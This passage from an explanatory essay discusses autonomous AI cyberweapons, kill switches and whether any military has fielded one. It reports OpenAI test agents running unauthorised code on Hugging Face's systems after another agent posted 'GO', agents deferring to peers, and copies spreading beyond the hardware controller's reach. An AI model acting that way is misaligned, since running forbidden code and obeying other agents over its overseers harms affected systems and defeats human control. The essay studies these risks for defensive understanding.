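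OpenAI could still end the tests because the agents were running on its computers. Nobody would have that power over copies on stolen machines in several countries, but outsiders might find other ways to interfere. One OpenAI agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Agents also held back when a peer asked them to wait. Defenders might be able to exploit this obedience by posting false orders to stop, but other people might use it to redirect the attack. Overall, AI makes a runaway weapon harder to stop, and a kill switch that needs the agent's cooperation is a poor substitute for control of the hardware.

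OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases. For now, staff who receive the most serious alerts must pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. A 30-minute limit would be far too slow for Slammer, but it is shorter than the 54 minutes Qwen needed for each new copy.

### Whether any military has fielded one

Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence in 2025 that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and none seems to have appeared since. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the nearest public case and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, though such a group is not necessarily part of the armed forces. The group used a commercial model, so the company that ran the model could intervene. Sharma reports that people still chose the targets and made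 the critical decisions in the attacks that Anthropic described in September 2026.

Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked the NSA's files, alleged that an agency programme called MonsterMind might strike back automatically at the source of an attack. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper by Vignard for a United Nations institute, repeats this as an allegation. It also notes that the 2012 American directive on autonomous weapons excluded cyber systems, reportedly because including them would have delayed the directive.

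The lack of public evidence is not very reassuring. The sabotage program fast16 dates from 2005, but researchers did not describe it until 2026. Hutchins told the Financial Times that the major powers build tools for future use, so outsiders see only the ones those powers have used. Given what free models can already do, some armed forces are probably at least testing such agents. If one escaped, investigators might learn less from its victims' computers than they did from Stuxnet's, because the model making its decisions could have been running elsewhere.
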